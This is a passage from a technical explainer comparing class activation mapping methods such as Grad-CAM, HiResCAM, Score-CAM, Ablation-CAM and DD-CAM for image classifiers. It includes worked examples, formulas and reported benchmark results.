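- **Size:** workers more often called the Grad-CAM map bigger in 16 of the 20 classes. For dogs, 71% of answers said so and 14% said the opposite. Potted plants went the other way, at 22% and 68%.
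- **Shape:** Grad-CAM's highlights more often looked smoother or rounder in all 20 classes.
- **Focus:** workers more often found Grad-CAM more focused on the object in 18 classes, with buses and potted plants as the exceptions.

When asked about focus, people usually thought Grad-CAM had found the object better, even though HiResCAM was provably exact on this network and Grad-CAM was not. Choosing a method by looking at a few examples is therefore risky. Draelos and Carin suggest that averaging can give too much weight to channels that happen to cover more of the object. This makes the map look more sensible and may help someone who wants to outline the object.

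The same effect can also make a heatmap highlight the wrong object. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would probably have blamed the model for Grad-CAM's error.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

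In most networks, nobody knows in advance which regions the model ignores, so *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* builds networks that cannot use a known part of the image and checks whether the heatmaps highlight that part.

The paper begins with a theorem about a network with just one convolutional layer, ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero, so the lower half of the image can't affect the score, apart from a little overlap at the border. All the other weights are random. If there are more than 20 filters, a cell's expected Grad-CAM value has a positive lower bound that grows with the brightness of the patch beneath it. This applies to the lower half too, so on average Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image that isn't black.

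The theorem describes an untrained network, and "expected" means averaged over random weights. Before training, a channel's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, so any given heatmap cell is positive in only about half of the random draws. The average is positive because ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so they don't cancel the positive ones. The paper defends the assumption of random weights by citing research in which networks stay close to their initial weights under certain conditions, but the result for a trained network is much stronger evidence.

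For that experiment, the team modified VGG16 by removing the last max pooling layer, which left final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, and permanently setting the first dense layer's weights for the lowest 9 rows to zero. The receptive fields of the upper 5 rows extend further down the image, so only the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows (24% of the image) have no effect on the output. After training on ImageNet, the network reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this masking. The drop may have been so small because the objects in ImageNet photographs are mostly near the centre.

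The team then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image shows two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blind band. The STACK-MIX images join the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another. An image generator made the STACK-GEN images from prompts for one animal stacked on top of another, so these images have no visible seam.

The table shows how strongly each method's map for the predicted class highlights the blind band. Each score is the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the band's values divided by that of the whole map, times 100. It isn't a percentage of the heat. A score of 22.7 means the band holds about 5% of the map's sum of squares, and a completely uniform map would score about 49.

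| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM get their weights from extra forward passes instead of gradients, yet they do about as badly as Grad-CAM. The fault therefore comes from giving each channel one weight for all positions, whether or not that weight is an averaged gradient. Eigen-CAM summarises the activations without considering any class, so it unsurprisingly scores about as high as a uniform map. The differences among the middle methods are small compared with their variation (Grad-CAM scores 22.7 ± 13.4 on STACK-MIX), so we can't tell from the table which of them is safest.

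These images are close to a worst case. The second animal activates the same filters in the blind band as in the visible part, and a channel with one weight for all positions has to highlight both. A photograph with plain grass at the bottom would probably give lower numbers. Ordinary networks also rarely ignore a region completely, so in most of them the error would be too much heat on places that matter little.

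HiResCAM's zero follows from its formula, because the gradient is zero wherever the mask cuts the connection. But its maps in this experiment leave the lower 61% of the image blank, when only 24% is invisible to the network. The pixels in between affect the score through cells higher up whose receptive fields include them. HiResCAM highlights the right cells, but enlarging the grid spreads each cell's value only over nearby pixels. So a blank region in a HiResCAM map doesn't prove that those pixels had no effect on the score.

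### Why the fault disappears with global average pooling

Grad-CAM reproduces CAM on networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. In these networks, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so HiResCAM multiplies every cell of the channel by the same number, and all three methods agree.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in fact agree on a larger group of networks. If the head begins with global average pooling, the score depends on a channel only through its average $F_k$, whatever layers come afterwards. By the chain rule,

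$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{1}{Z} \frac{\partial y}{\partial F_k}$$

which doesn't vary with position. Several layers may follow the pooling, and the target score may be a probability or a similarity instead of a logit. Only CAM itself needs a single linear layer.

The masked experiment is limited evidence about modern classifiers. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* justifies the theorem's single linear layer by noting that this design has been dominant since ResNet. But the theorem needs a separate weight for each position, and a ResNet pools before its linear layer, so its weights apply to all positions alike. Setting some of those weights to zero therefore can't remove the influence of only the lowest rows of the final feature maps.

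The fault can return in a ResNet if the target layer is an earlier one, often chosen for its finer grid, because the later convolutions and ReLUs can make the gradient vary from cell to cell. It can also affect detectors and networks that flatten their feature maps, like VGG16. Computing both maps is an easy check, because they use the same gradients. If they agree, averaging hasn't harmed the map for that image; otherwise, the Grad-CAM map needs other evidence to be trusted.

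### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Several other methods keep one weight per channel but calculate it differently. They address other problems and cannot fix the example at the start of this section. That example has only one channel, so every positive weight gives the same map after normalisation.

Grad-CAM++ is meant for images that contain several instances of an object. The instances may activate different channels or cover areas of different sizes, and a plain average can then undervalue some of them. Grad-CAM++ replaces it with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

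$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} a^k_{ij} \, \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \right), \qquad a^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}}$$

with $a^k_{ij} = 0$ where the gradient is zero. The formula comes from a derivation with second and third derivatives, which become powers of the ordinary gradient if one treats the class score as the exponential of the logit.

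Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found several mistakes in this derivation. It starts from one equation per class with many unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions. It also treats the coefficients as constants while differentiating, although they depend on the activations. They compare this to solving $ax = x^2$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $a = 2x$, when the answer is $a = x$. The choice of exponential is also arbitrary, since $e^{2S}$ would be just as valid and give different coefficients.

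A formula with a faulty derivation can still work well, so Lerma and Lucas's measurements matter more than the flaw in the derivation. On VGG16, the second term in the denominator of the Grad-CAM++ coefficients was usually small compared with the first, which is 2, so nearly all the coefficients were about 1/2. They ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53 for one typical image, and the pattern held across 10,000 images. Multiplying every gradient by 1/2 has no effect after normalisation, so in practice Grad-CAM++ is Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. Lerma and Lucas report that in most cases it does not significantly outperform that simpler version. The rare coefficients far from 1/2 are hardly an advantage, because they can become extreme when the second term is close to −2 and the denominator is therefore close to zero. In one case the coefficient reached about −1.4 million.

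If the coefficients are nearly constant, they can't do much to correct for differences in size. A single weight also scales every instance in a channel equally, so Grad-CAM++ can raise a weak instance relative to a strong one only if the two activate different channels.

Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients, which can make its heatmaps misleading on pooled networks, where Grad-CAM's averaging causes no error. Suppose two channels with classifier weights 1 and −1 both have an activation of 4 in the same cell. Their contributions to the score, 4 and −4, cancel, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all give the cell 0. Grad-CAM++ gives the negative channel a weight of zero and so highlights the cell. There seems to be little reason to prefer Grad-CAM++ for explaining a classifier such as ResNet-50.

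### XGrad-CAM: the right total in the wrong places

In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) asked why the average gradient should be the channel weight. They began with two properties a map should have. *Conservation* requires the whole map to sum to the score. *Sensitivity* requires each channel's contributions to the map to sum to the drop in score when that channel is set to zero. Ablation-CAM measures this drop directly, by removing one channel at a time, and bases its weights on it.

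For networks whose only non-linear function is ReLU, Fu and colleagues proved that

$$S_c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the effects of the biases in the later layers. The double sum is the total of the HiResCAM map before ReLU. XGrad-CAM chooses its weights so that each channel keeps its share of this total:

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{p,q} A^k_{pq}} \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

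This is an average of the gradients in which active cells count more. It satisfies the two properties only approximately, because it ignores $\varepsilon$ and the effect of removing one channel on the gradients of the others. Fu and colleagues measured both ignored terms on 1,000 images. The terms were small on average in the last spatial layers of five networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-101, but large in shallow layers, so the justification for XGrad-CAM doesn't hold there.

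XGrad-CAM fixes one of the errors from the start of this section. When the bottom-left weight was −5, a cell with no activation made Grad-CAM's map go blank. That cell contributes nothing in XGrad-CAM, so the channel weight is 1/4 × 4 = 1 and the map shows heat again.

The map, [[1, 0], [0, 3]], still peaks at the cell that the head ignores. Yet it satisfies both properties exactly, since its values sum to 4, which is the score, and removing the channel would lower the score by 4. Both properties concern sums over all positions, so a map can satisfy them and still put heat in the wrong place. XGrad-CAM takes the amount that HiResCAM assigns to a channel and spreads it out in proportion to the channel's activations. This is consistent with its result in the masked experiment, where it did no better than Grad-CAM.

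### Integrated Grad-CAM and saturation

A gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it can be misleading when the score has stopped responding to an activation, a problem called saturation. Suppose a head computes the score 1 − ReLU(1 − a) from a single activation $a$. The score rises with $a$ until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At $a = 2$ the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the cell no heat, although setting $a$ to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

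Integrated Grad-CAM deals with it by collecting gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, brighten the image from black in $m$ equal steps and compute

$$L = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}(t)} \left[ A^k(t) - A^k(0) \right] \right)$$

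where $A^k(t)$ is the channel at step $t$ and $A^k(0)$ is the channel for the black image. They describe this as averaging the Grad-CAM maps of the brightened copies, which is accurate if the black image produces no activations in the target layer. In the saturated example, if $a$ grows evenly from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. With many steps the formula gives the cell about 0.25, so it appears on the map.

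However, Integrated Grad-CAM's values don't add up to the score. Integrated Gradients, the pixel-level method that inspired it, would assign the full 1 to the cell because it multiplies each gradient by the change during that step. Integrated Grad-CAM multiplies by the change since the start of the path instead. It also still uses one weight per channel at each step, although the weights can change between steps. In the example with the ignored cell, where the head is linear, brightening the channel evenly produces a map that peaks at the bottom right at every step, so the average map peaks there too.

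Sattarzadeh and colleagues tested the method on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. "Heat inside object" is the percentage of the map's total heat that falls within the marked area. "Confidence drop" is the average percentage of confidence lost when only the hottest 15% of pixels remain, so lower is better.

| Network | Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
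| VGG-16 | Heat inside object | 55.44 | 46.29 | 55.94 |
| VGG-16 | Confidence drop | 49.47 | 60.63 | 47.96 |
| ResNet-50 | Heat inside object | 60.08 | 47.78 | 60.41 |
| ResNet-50 | Confidence drop | 35.80 | 41.77 | 34.49 |

Integration improves every number, but only slightly. With 20 steps it took 54.8 milliseconds per image instead of 11.3, and the results in the table used 50 steps. The gains may be larger on a few saturated images, but the averages suggest that saturation is seldom a serious problem for Grad-CAM on these networks. Grad-CAM++ was clearly worse than plain Grad-CAM on both measures, which fits the idea that dropping negative gradients spreads the heat too widely.

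In a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, the logit's gradient at the last convolutional layer is set by a fixed classifier weight, so the logit can't saturate there. CAM already gives an exact breakdown of the logit, and integrating gradients only mixes in the maps of darker images. Integration makes more sense for heads with hidden layers, or for probabilities, which level off near 1.

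Gradients can also be noisy. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes two remedies. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, but this can lose fine detail. SSG-CAM smooths the gradients and adds a second-order term to reduce saturation. Gradients become less reliable in earlier layers, so Relevance-CAM replaces them with a rule for passing the score back through the network.

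### LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM: fair shares for channels

LIFT-CAM and ShapleyCAM (2025) base the channel weights on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the $K$ channels and the winnings are the score. Let $v(T)$ be the score when only the channels in the set $T$ are present and the others have a reference value, such as zero. The share of channel $k$ is

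$$\phi_k = \sum_{T \not\ni k} \frac{|T|! \, (K - |T| - 1)!}{K!} \left[ v(T \cup \{k\}) - v(T) \right]$$

A channel's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score when it joins the other channels, averaged over every order in which the channels could join. It is the only rule for dividing the score among channels that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a channel that never changes the score gets a share of zero.

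The exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of channels, which is infeasible for the 2048 channels of a ResNet-50. LIFT-CAM therefore approximates the shares with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with a reference value and traces the resulting change in the score back through the network. Eshghi and colleagues report that, in tests on ImageNet samples that delete or insert the highlighted pixels, LIFT-CAM did better than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They also note that its results depend on the choice of reference.

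ShapleyCAM uses the gradient together with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the effect of one activation depends on the others. Suppose the score is the product of two single-cell channels that both have the value 2. The score is 4, and both gradients are 2. Multiplying gradient by activation assigns 4 to each channel, 8 in total, so it counts their joint effect twice. If the score is quadratic in the activations and absent channels are set to zero, the exact Shapley value is

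$$\phi_k = \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{1}{2} (HA)^k_{ij} \right)$$

where $HA$ is the Hessian multiplied by all the activations. In this example, the correction lowers each share from 4 to 2, and the two shares add up to the score. The scores of real networks are rarely quadratic, so for them a formula like this is only an approximation. Eshghi and colleagues list the second-order computation and the choice of $v$ as the method's main drawbacks.

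Both methods still weight whole channels. In the example with the ignored cell, the only channel has a Shapley value of 4, which is correct, but multiplying the channel by any positive weight still puts the peak at the bottom right. If the players are the individual cells instead, their Shapley values on that linear head are 4 for the top-left cell and 0 for the others, which is exactly the HiResCAM map.

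## Weighting channels without gradients

Some methods compute channel weights from forward passes alone. They change the image or the feature maps, run the model again and measure how much the score changes. The usual reason for avoiding gradients is that they measure only local sensitivity, which, as Eshghi and colleagues point out, may not match what a feature contributed. For example, gradients miss the contribution of saturated activations.

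A more practical reason to avoid gradients is that software for running finished models often has no backward pass. Gradient-free methods differ in the access they need. Score-CAM must read the feature maps, and Ablation-CAM must also change them. RISE needs only the model's output, so it is the only one of the three that works on a model behind a web interface. *Shap-CAM* (2022) adds the security argument that earlier researchers fooled gradient-based explanations by manipulating the gradients, with no noticeable change to the images.

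Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, also argue that gradients rank channels wrongly. They masked the image with one channel at a time, leaving visible only the region where that channel was active. Of three channels, the one covering the head had the largest Grad-CAM weight (0.035, against 0.027 and 0.021) but raised the class score least. This shows that the two measures disagree, but not which one is wrong. A gradient weight is an effect per unit of activation, so a channel with a large weight and weak activations can contribute little. Grad-CAM accounts for this by multiplying each channel by its weight.

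### Score-CAM step by step

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the target layer.
2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the image and rescale it so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum 1. Call the result $H^k$. A channel that is zero everywhere has no range to divide by, so the program must skip it.
3. Multiply the image $X$ by $H^k$, pixel by pixel. The photograph stays visible where the channel is active and fades out elsewhere.
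4. Run the model on each masked image and subtract the score of a baseline image $X_b$:

$$S_k = f_c(X \odot H^k) - f_c(X_b)$$

5. Turn these scores into channel weights with a softmax over the channels:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

6. Multiply the original channels by their weights, add them up and apply ReLU.

Wang and colleagues set the baseline to zero. Their preprocessing subtracts ImageNet's average colour, so if the masking comes afterwards, the hidden parts turn grey rather than black. *Poly-CAM* (2022) lists black, grey and blurred baselines in earlier work. The subtraction in step 4 doesn't change the final weights, because it lowers every $S_k$ by the same amount and the softmax cancels it. The choice of baseline therefore matters only because it determines what the hidden pixels look like.

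### Which score goes into the softmax

The ratio of two weights depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_j} = e^{S_i - S_j}$$

If the scores are probabilities, they can't differ by more than 1, so no weight can be more than $e$ (about 2.72) times another. Suppose one of the 2048 masks for a ResNet-50 gives a probability of 1 and all the others give 0. That mask's channel then gets 0.13% of the total weight, and each of the others gets about 0.05%. The map is close to a plain sum of all the channels, and it would look almost the same for any class.

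The algorithm that Wang and colleagues print uses the logit, which removes this limit but risks giving a few channels nearly all the weight. For example, three channels with logits of 10, 8 and 5 get weights of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

The paper isn't consistent, though, because its notation section defines the model's output as a probability. Later papers also describe the method differently. *Poly-CAM* describes the weight as a change in the softmax output. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses the probability itself as the weight, with no softmax over the channels, so a channel whose mask gives a probability near zero adds almost nothing to the map. These versions can produce different maps from the same network, and readers can't tell from "Score-CAM" in a caption which one was used.

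Wang and colleagues compared weights with and without the softmax on a photograph of a dog and a cat, with "tiger cat" as the target class. The map highlighted both animals when the weights were raw logits, but only the cat when they were passed through a softmax. This would be expected if the softmax works on logits, because logits of 10 and 8 are fairly similar as weights, but after the softmax the first is 7.4 times the second.

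The softmax gives every channel a positive weight, even if its masked image scored worse than the baseline. If the target layer ends in a ReLU, its channels have no negative values, so the ReLU in step 6 does nothing. Score-CAM therefore can't show evidence against the class.

### What the masks measure

A channel's Score-CAM weight depends on the channel's shape, not on how the head uses the channel. Suppose the two channels from the Grad-CAM++ example, whose contributions to a cell cancel, are zero everywhere else. Their masks are identical, so Score-CAM gives them equal positive weights and highlights the cell, where CAM gives 0. Score-CAM would also highlight a channel with no connection to the class score. Someone could therefore manipulate the heatmaps without changing any prediction by adding such a channel with very large activations in a corner of the image.

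Masks from different channels also overlap. If 300 channels respond to a dog's head, their masks all reveal the head, and each channel gets credit for all the evidence there, so the final sum counts that evidence many times.

Another objection is that a photograph fading into grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. Wang and colleagues use smooth masks instead of hard-edged ones, which avoids artificial outlines but still produces unnatural images.

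The Score-CAM paper reports a test of the maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG16. Each photograph was multiplied by its heatmap, with half of the pixels blanked out, and run through the model again. Confidence in the class fell by an average of 31.5% for Score-CAM, 45.5% for Grad-CAM++ and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. It rose in 30.6% of the photographs for Score-CAM and in 19.6% for Grad-CAM. The test favours Score-CAM because it repeats the operation by which Score-CAM chooses its weights.

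Other tests give a less clear result. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026, *Fusion-CAM*) ran the deletion test on ResNet-50, along with its reverse, the insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image, hottest first. On ImageNet, Score-CAM did better than Grad-CAM at insertion (64.90 against 61.19, higher is better) but worse at deletion (21.13 against 18.23, lower is better). On PASCAL VOC, Score-CAM did better at both.

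The ImageNet result makes sense for a method that rewards regions that are enough for a high score when shown alone. In a photograph of two dogs, showing either dog may be enough, even though hiding either one may change the score little. *Poly-CAM* also measures how far the score falls when the channel's region is hidden, and one of its variants adds the effects of showing and hiding. This measures the region's influence more fully, but it needs extra forward passes and still tests the region instead of the channel.

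### RISE: random masks

RISE also runs the model on masked images, but generates its masks at random. It makes thousands of coarse binary grids, enlarges them to image size and records the class score for each masked copy. The heatmap is the sum of the masks, each multiplied by its score. A pixel is hot if the score tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

RISE's random masks don't depend on a target layer, so errors in the feature maps can't affect its heatmap. But the heatmap is noisy, and a different set of random masks changes it somewhat. Score-CAM's masks follow regions that the network responds to, so fewer of them cover arbitrary patches. Wang and colleagues measured an average drop of 47.0% for RISE, about the same as for Grad-CAM.

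### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and remove channels inside the network. They set one channel to zero, run the rest of the network and record the new score $y_{-k}$. The channel weight is the relative drop:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{y - y_{-k}}{y}$$

Take the two-channel example again, [[4, 0], [0, 0]] with classifier weight 1 and [[0, 0], [0, 2]] with classifier weight −1. The score is 0.5. Without the first channel it is −0.5, a drop of 1, and without the second it is 1, a drop of −0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives channel weights of 2 and −1, so the map before ReLU is

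$$2 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ablation-CAM gives the correct signs here, which Score-CAM could not. But the exact CAM is [[4, 0], [0, −2]], so Ablation-CAM doubles the first channel's strength relative to the second. The drop in score already includes the size of the activations, and multiplying by the channel counts it again. Dividing by the score makes no difference after normalisation if the score is positive, but a negative logit, which is common for unlikely classes, flips the sign of every weight.

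Removing a channel is a large change, so Ablation-CAM detects saturated evidence that a gradient misses. But it misses redundant channels. If either of two channels is enough to keep the score at its maximum, removing one at a time never lowers the score, and both get a weight of zero. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) treats the ablation drop as a rough approximation to the Shapley value, based on one order of removal instead of all of them. It also notes that the weights don't add up to the change in score from removing all the channels.

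Ablating channels partly addresses the objection about strange images. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026) argue that a hidden pixel has no neutral colour, whereas zero is a natural value for a channel because it means that the filter found nothing. Zeros are common after a ReLU, but if one fur detector is set to zero for a dog photograph while a hundred others stay active, the head may receive a combination of activations that it has never received before.

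In a supplement to their paper, Desai and Ramaswamy kept the same number of pixels for every method, so that none could score better just by revealing more of the image. With the highest-scoring 30% of pixels kept on VGG-16, confidence fell by 38.85% for Ablation-CAM, 43.36% for Grad-CAM and 60.01% for Grad-CAM++. On ResNet-50, with 20% kept, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM were nearly equal at 31.01% and 31.70%. They had expected this near tie because ResNet-50 has no hidden fully connected layers. On such a network, Grad-CAM already reproduces the exact CAM, so ablation offers little improvement.

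Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM still give each channel the same weight at all positions, which is why both highlighted the blind band in the masked-network experiment.

### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM (Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020) uses neither gradients nor class scores. It treats each cell of the feature map as a list of its values in all the channels, then finds the mixture of channels that accounts for the most variation between cells. This mixture is the first principal component of the features, and the heatmap shows each cell's value on it.

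In the two-channel example, the four cells are (4, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 2). If the program doesn't subtract the mean first, the first component is channel 1 alone and the map is [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. A class with the opposite classifier weights would get the same map, although the top-left cell lowers that class's score. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so a program needs a rule to keep the map from being inverted.

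Muhammad and Yeasin report that Eigen-CAM is robust to errors made by the fully connected layers. This is because it leaves the classifier out of the calculation. That helps in finding an object the classifier has mislabelled, but *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) states that Eigen-CAM does not reflect a region's contribution to the class prediction. A caption should therefore describe an Eigen-CAM heatmap as a map of the dominant features, without naming a class.

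### What the methods cost

The table shows the computation needed after the first forward pass to make one heatmap for ResNet-50. The target layer has 2048 channels of 7 × 7 cells each.

| Method | Further passes |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 backward pass |
| Eigen-CAM | none, only the principal component |
| Score-CAM | 2048 forward passes through the whole network |
| Ablation-CAM | 2048 forward passes through the head |
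| RISE | thousands of forward passes through the whole network |
| Recipro-CAM | 49 forward passes through the head |

Programs run many masked copies in one batch, but the process is still slow. Dekdegue and colleagues measured 0.028 seconds per ImageNet photograph for Grad-CAM and 4.036 for Score-CAM. At those rates, 5,000 images would take just over two minutes with Grad-CAM and more than five and a half hours with Score-CAM. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that gradient-free methods are typically hundreds of times slower than gradient-based ones, though sometimes more accurate.

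The simplest way to reduce computation is to test channels in groups. Group-CAM merges similar channels into one mask and took 0.498 seconds in the same comparison. Cluster-CAM forms the groups with a clustering algorithm, and Ablation-CAM++ removes groups of channels instead of single ones. The number of passes depends on the number of groups, but all channels in a group get the same result, even if the head uses them differently. For CLIP, gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose which channels to mask.

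Recipro-CAM tests positions instead of channels. It keeps the features at one position of the target layer, suppresses the rest and uses the resulting score as the heat of that position. It is therefore not limited to one weight per channel. In the earlier example, where the channel is [[1, 0], [0, 3]] and the head uses only the top-left cell, keeping one cell at a time gives the scores [[4, 0], [0, 0]], the same as HiResCAM. Recipro-CAM can miss evidence that depends on several positions together. For example, if a head responds only when it receives both an ear and a muzzle, keeping either position alone does not raise the score.

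### DD-CAM: the smallest set of channels that keeps the prediction

DD-CAM looks for a small set of channels that is enough to preserve the model's top class. It uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to a small part that still crashes it. The search removes half of the channels and runs the head. If the predicted class stays the same, the search discards that half permanently. If removing either half changes the class, the search tries smaller groups, down to single channels. It stops when removing any one remaining channel would change the prediction, a property called 1-minimality. DD-CAM then weights the remaining channels by ablating them within the set, and their weighted sum is the map.

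Several such sets can exist, and DD-CAM shows the first one its search finds. If a dog's head and its paws would each be enough to support the prediction, the map may leave one of them out. A region that is cold on the map may therefore still have influenced the model's prediction.

For networks whose head is only pooling and a linear layer, Khadka and colleagues save time by testing each channel once, in order. They claim the same guarantee for this shortcut, but the guarantee can fail when some channels lower the class's score. Suppose three channels contribute 2, 2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, so the lead is 1. Removing either of the first two would make the lead −1, so both stay. Removing the third raises it to 4, so the third goes. Either of the first two could now go as well, since the lead would still be 2, but the search has already passed them. A second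 pass would remove one of them.

Khadka and colleagues tested eight ImageNet models on 2,000 photographs. Two of the models were vision transformers, which represent each square of the image by a vector called a patch token. For these two, DD-CAM removes tokens instead of channels. The scores below are for ADCC, a composite measure (higher is better). ADCC also rewards small maps, whether or not the model relied on a small region. Times are relative to Grad-CAM in the same group.

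| Method | ADCC, linear heads | ADCC, VGG heads | ADCC, transformers | Time, linear heads | Time, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8010 | 0.7437 | 0.1721 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | 0.7937 | 0.7740 | 0.8103 | 69 | 98 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.7803 | 0.7507 | 0.4389 | 64 | 167 |
| Recipro-CAM | 0.7649 | 0.7754 | 0.6889 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| DD-CAM | 0.8087 | 0.7873 | 0.7985 | 64 | 47 |

DD-CAM had the best value in 15 of 18 comparisons across six measures. On transformers, Score-CAM had a higher ADCC (0.8103 against 0.7985), but it took about twice as long and its average drop in confidence was 0.1529, compared with 0.0832 for DD-CAM.

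On linear heads, the gradient-free methods have almost no advantage over Grad-CAM, and all of them except Recipro-CAM take more than 60 times as long. The share of photographs in which the map raised confidence was 0.4673 for DD-CAM and 0.4200 for Grad-CAM, but some of that lead may not be real. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give identical maps on these networks if the target layer feeds directly into the pooling, and their ADCC scores match, yet XGrad-CAM's share was only 0.3740. This unexplained gap is about as large as DD-CAM's lead. The case for forward-only methods is stronger on transformers, where Grad-CAM scored only 0.1721.

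On 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' boxes was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for Recipro-CAM, 0.060 for Grad-CAM and 0.055 for Score-CAM. These scores measure only localisation accuracy.

### Fusion-CAM: mixing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM

Fusion-CAM needs a gradient as well as the masked forward passes. Dekdegue and colleagues first set the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map's pixels to zero. They use this map and the Score-CAM map as masks on the image, and add the two maps in proportion to the class scores that they preserve. The last step compares this sum with the Score-CAM map at every pixel, after weighting both by their scores. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two values and $s = 1 - |L_1 - L_2|$ is their similarity, the result is

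$$L = s \max(L_1, L_2) + (1 - s)\, \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2}$$

The stated purpose is to reinforce pixels on which the maps agree, but where they agree exactly, the maximum equals the average, so the formula adds nothing to the average. With $d = |L_1 - L_2|$, the result exceeds the average by $d(1 - d)/2$, which is largest when the maps differ by 0.5. The rule therefore mainly brightens pixels on which the maps partly disagree.

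Brighter maps have an advantage in the main test, which multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the model's confidence drops. Adding Fusion-CAM's last step lowered the average drop on ImageNet from 15.26% to 13.25%, compared with 20.13% for Score-CAM and 16.34% for Union-CAM, an earlier combination of the two kinds of map. In the same table, Grad-CAM has 26.32% and XGrad-CAM 22.53%, although the two should coincide on the last layer of a ResNet-50. The choice of layer or some detail of the implementation therefore seems to make a bigger difference than the three points between Fusion-CAM and Union-CAM.

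Fusion-CAM also had the highest insertion score on ImageNet, at 67.12, but its deletion score of 19.26 was worse than Grad-CAM's 18.23 and Group-CAM's 17.86. Dekdegue and colleagues subtract deletion from insertion to get an overall score, which was 47.86 for Fusion-CAM and 47.62 for Group-CAM. For nearly the same result, Fusion-CAM took 4.219 seconds per photograph, more than eight times as long as Group-CAM. Its lead was larger on the leaf photographs of the Plant Village dataset, where it scored 52.47 against 47.27 for Score-CAM and 42.34 for Group-CAM, so the extra time may be worthwhile for scattered marks such as leaf lesions.

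## Choosing the layer

Every method described so far except RISE needs a target layer, and changing the layer can alter a heatmap more than changing the method. Later layers respond to whole objects but have coarse grids. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

### What one cell covers

ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-pixel image in four stages. For each stage, the table lists the output grid, the square of pixels each cell covers in the enlarged map, and the width of the cell's receptive field.

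| Stage | Grid | Pixels per cell | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 35 pixels |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 91 pixels |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 267 pixels |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 427 pixels |

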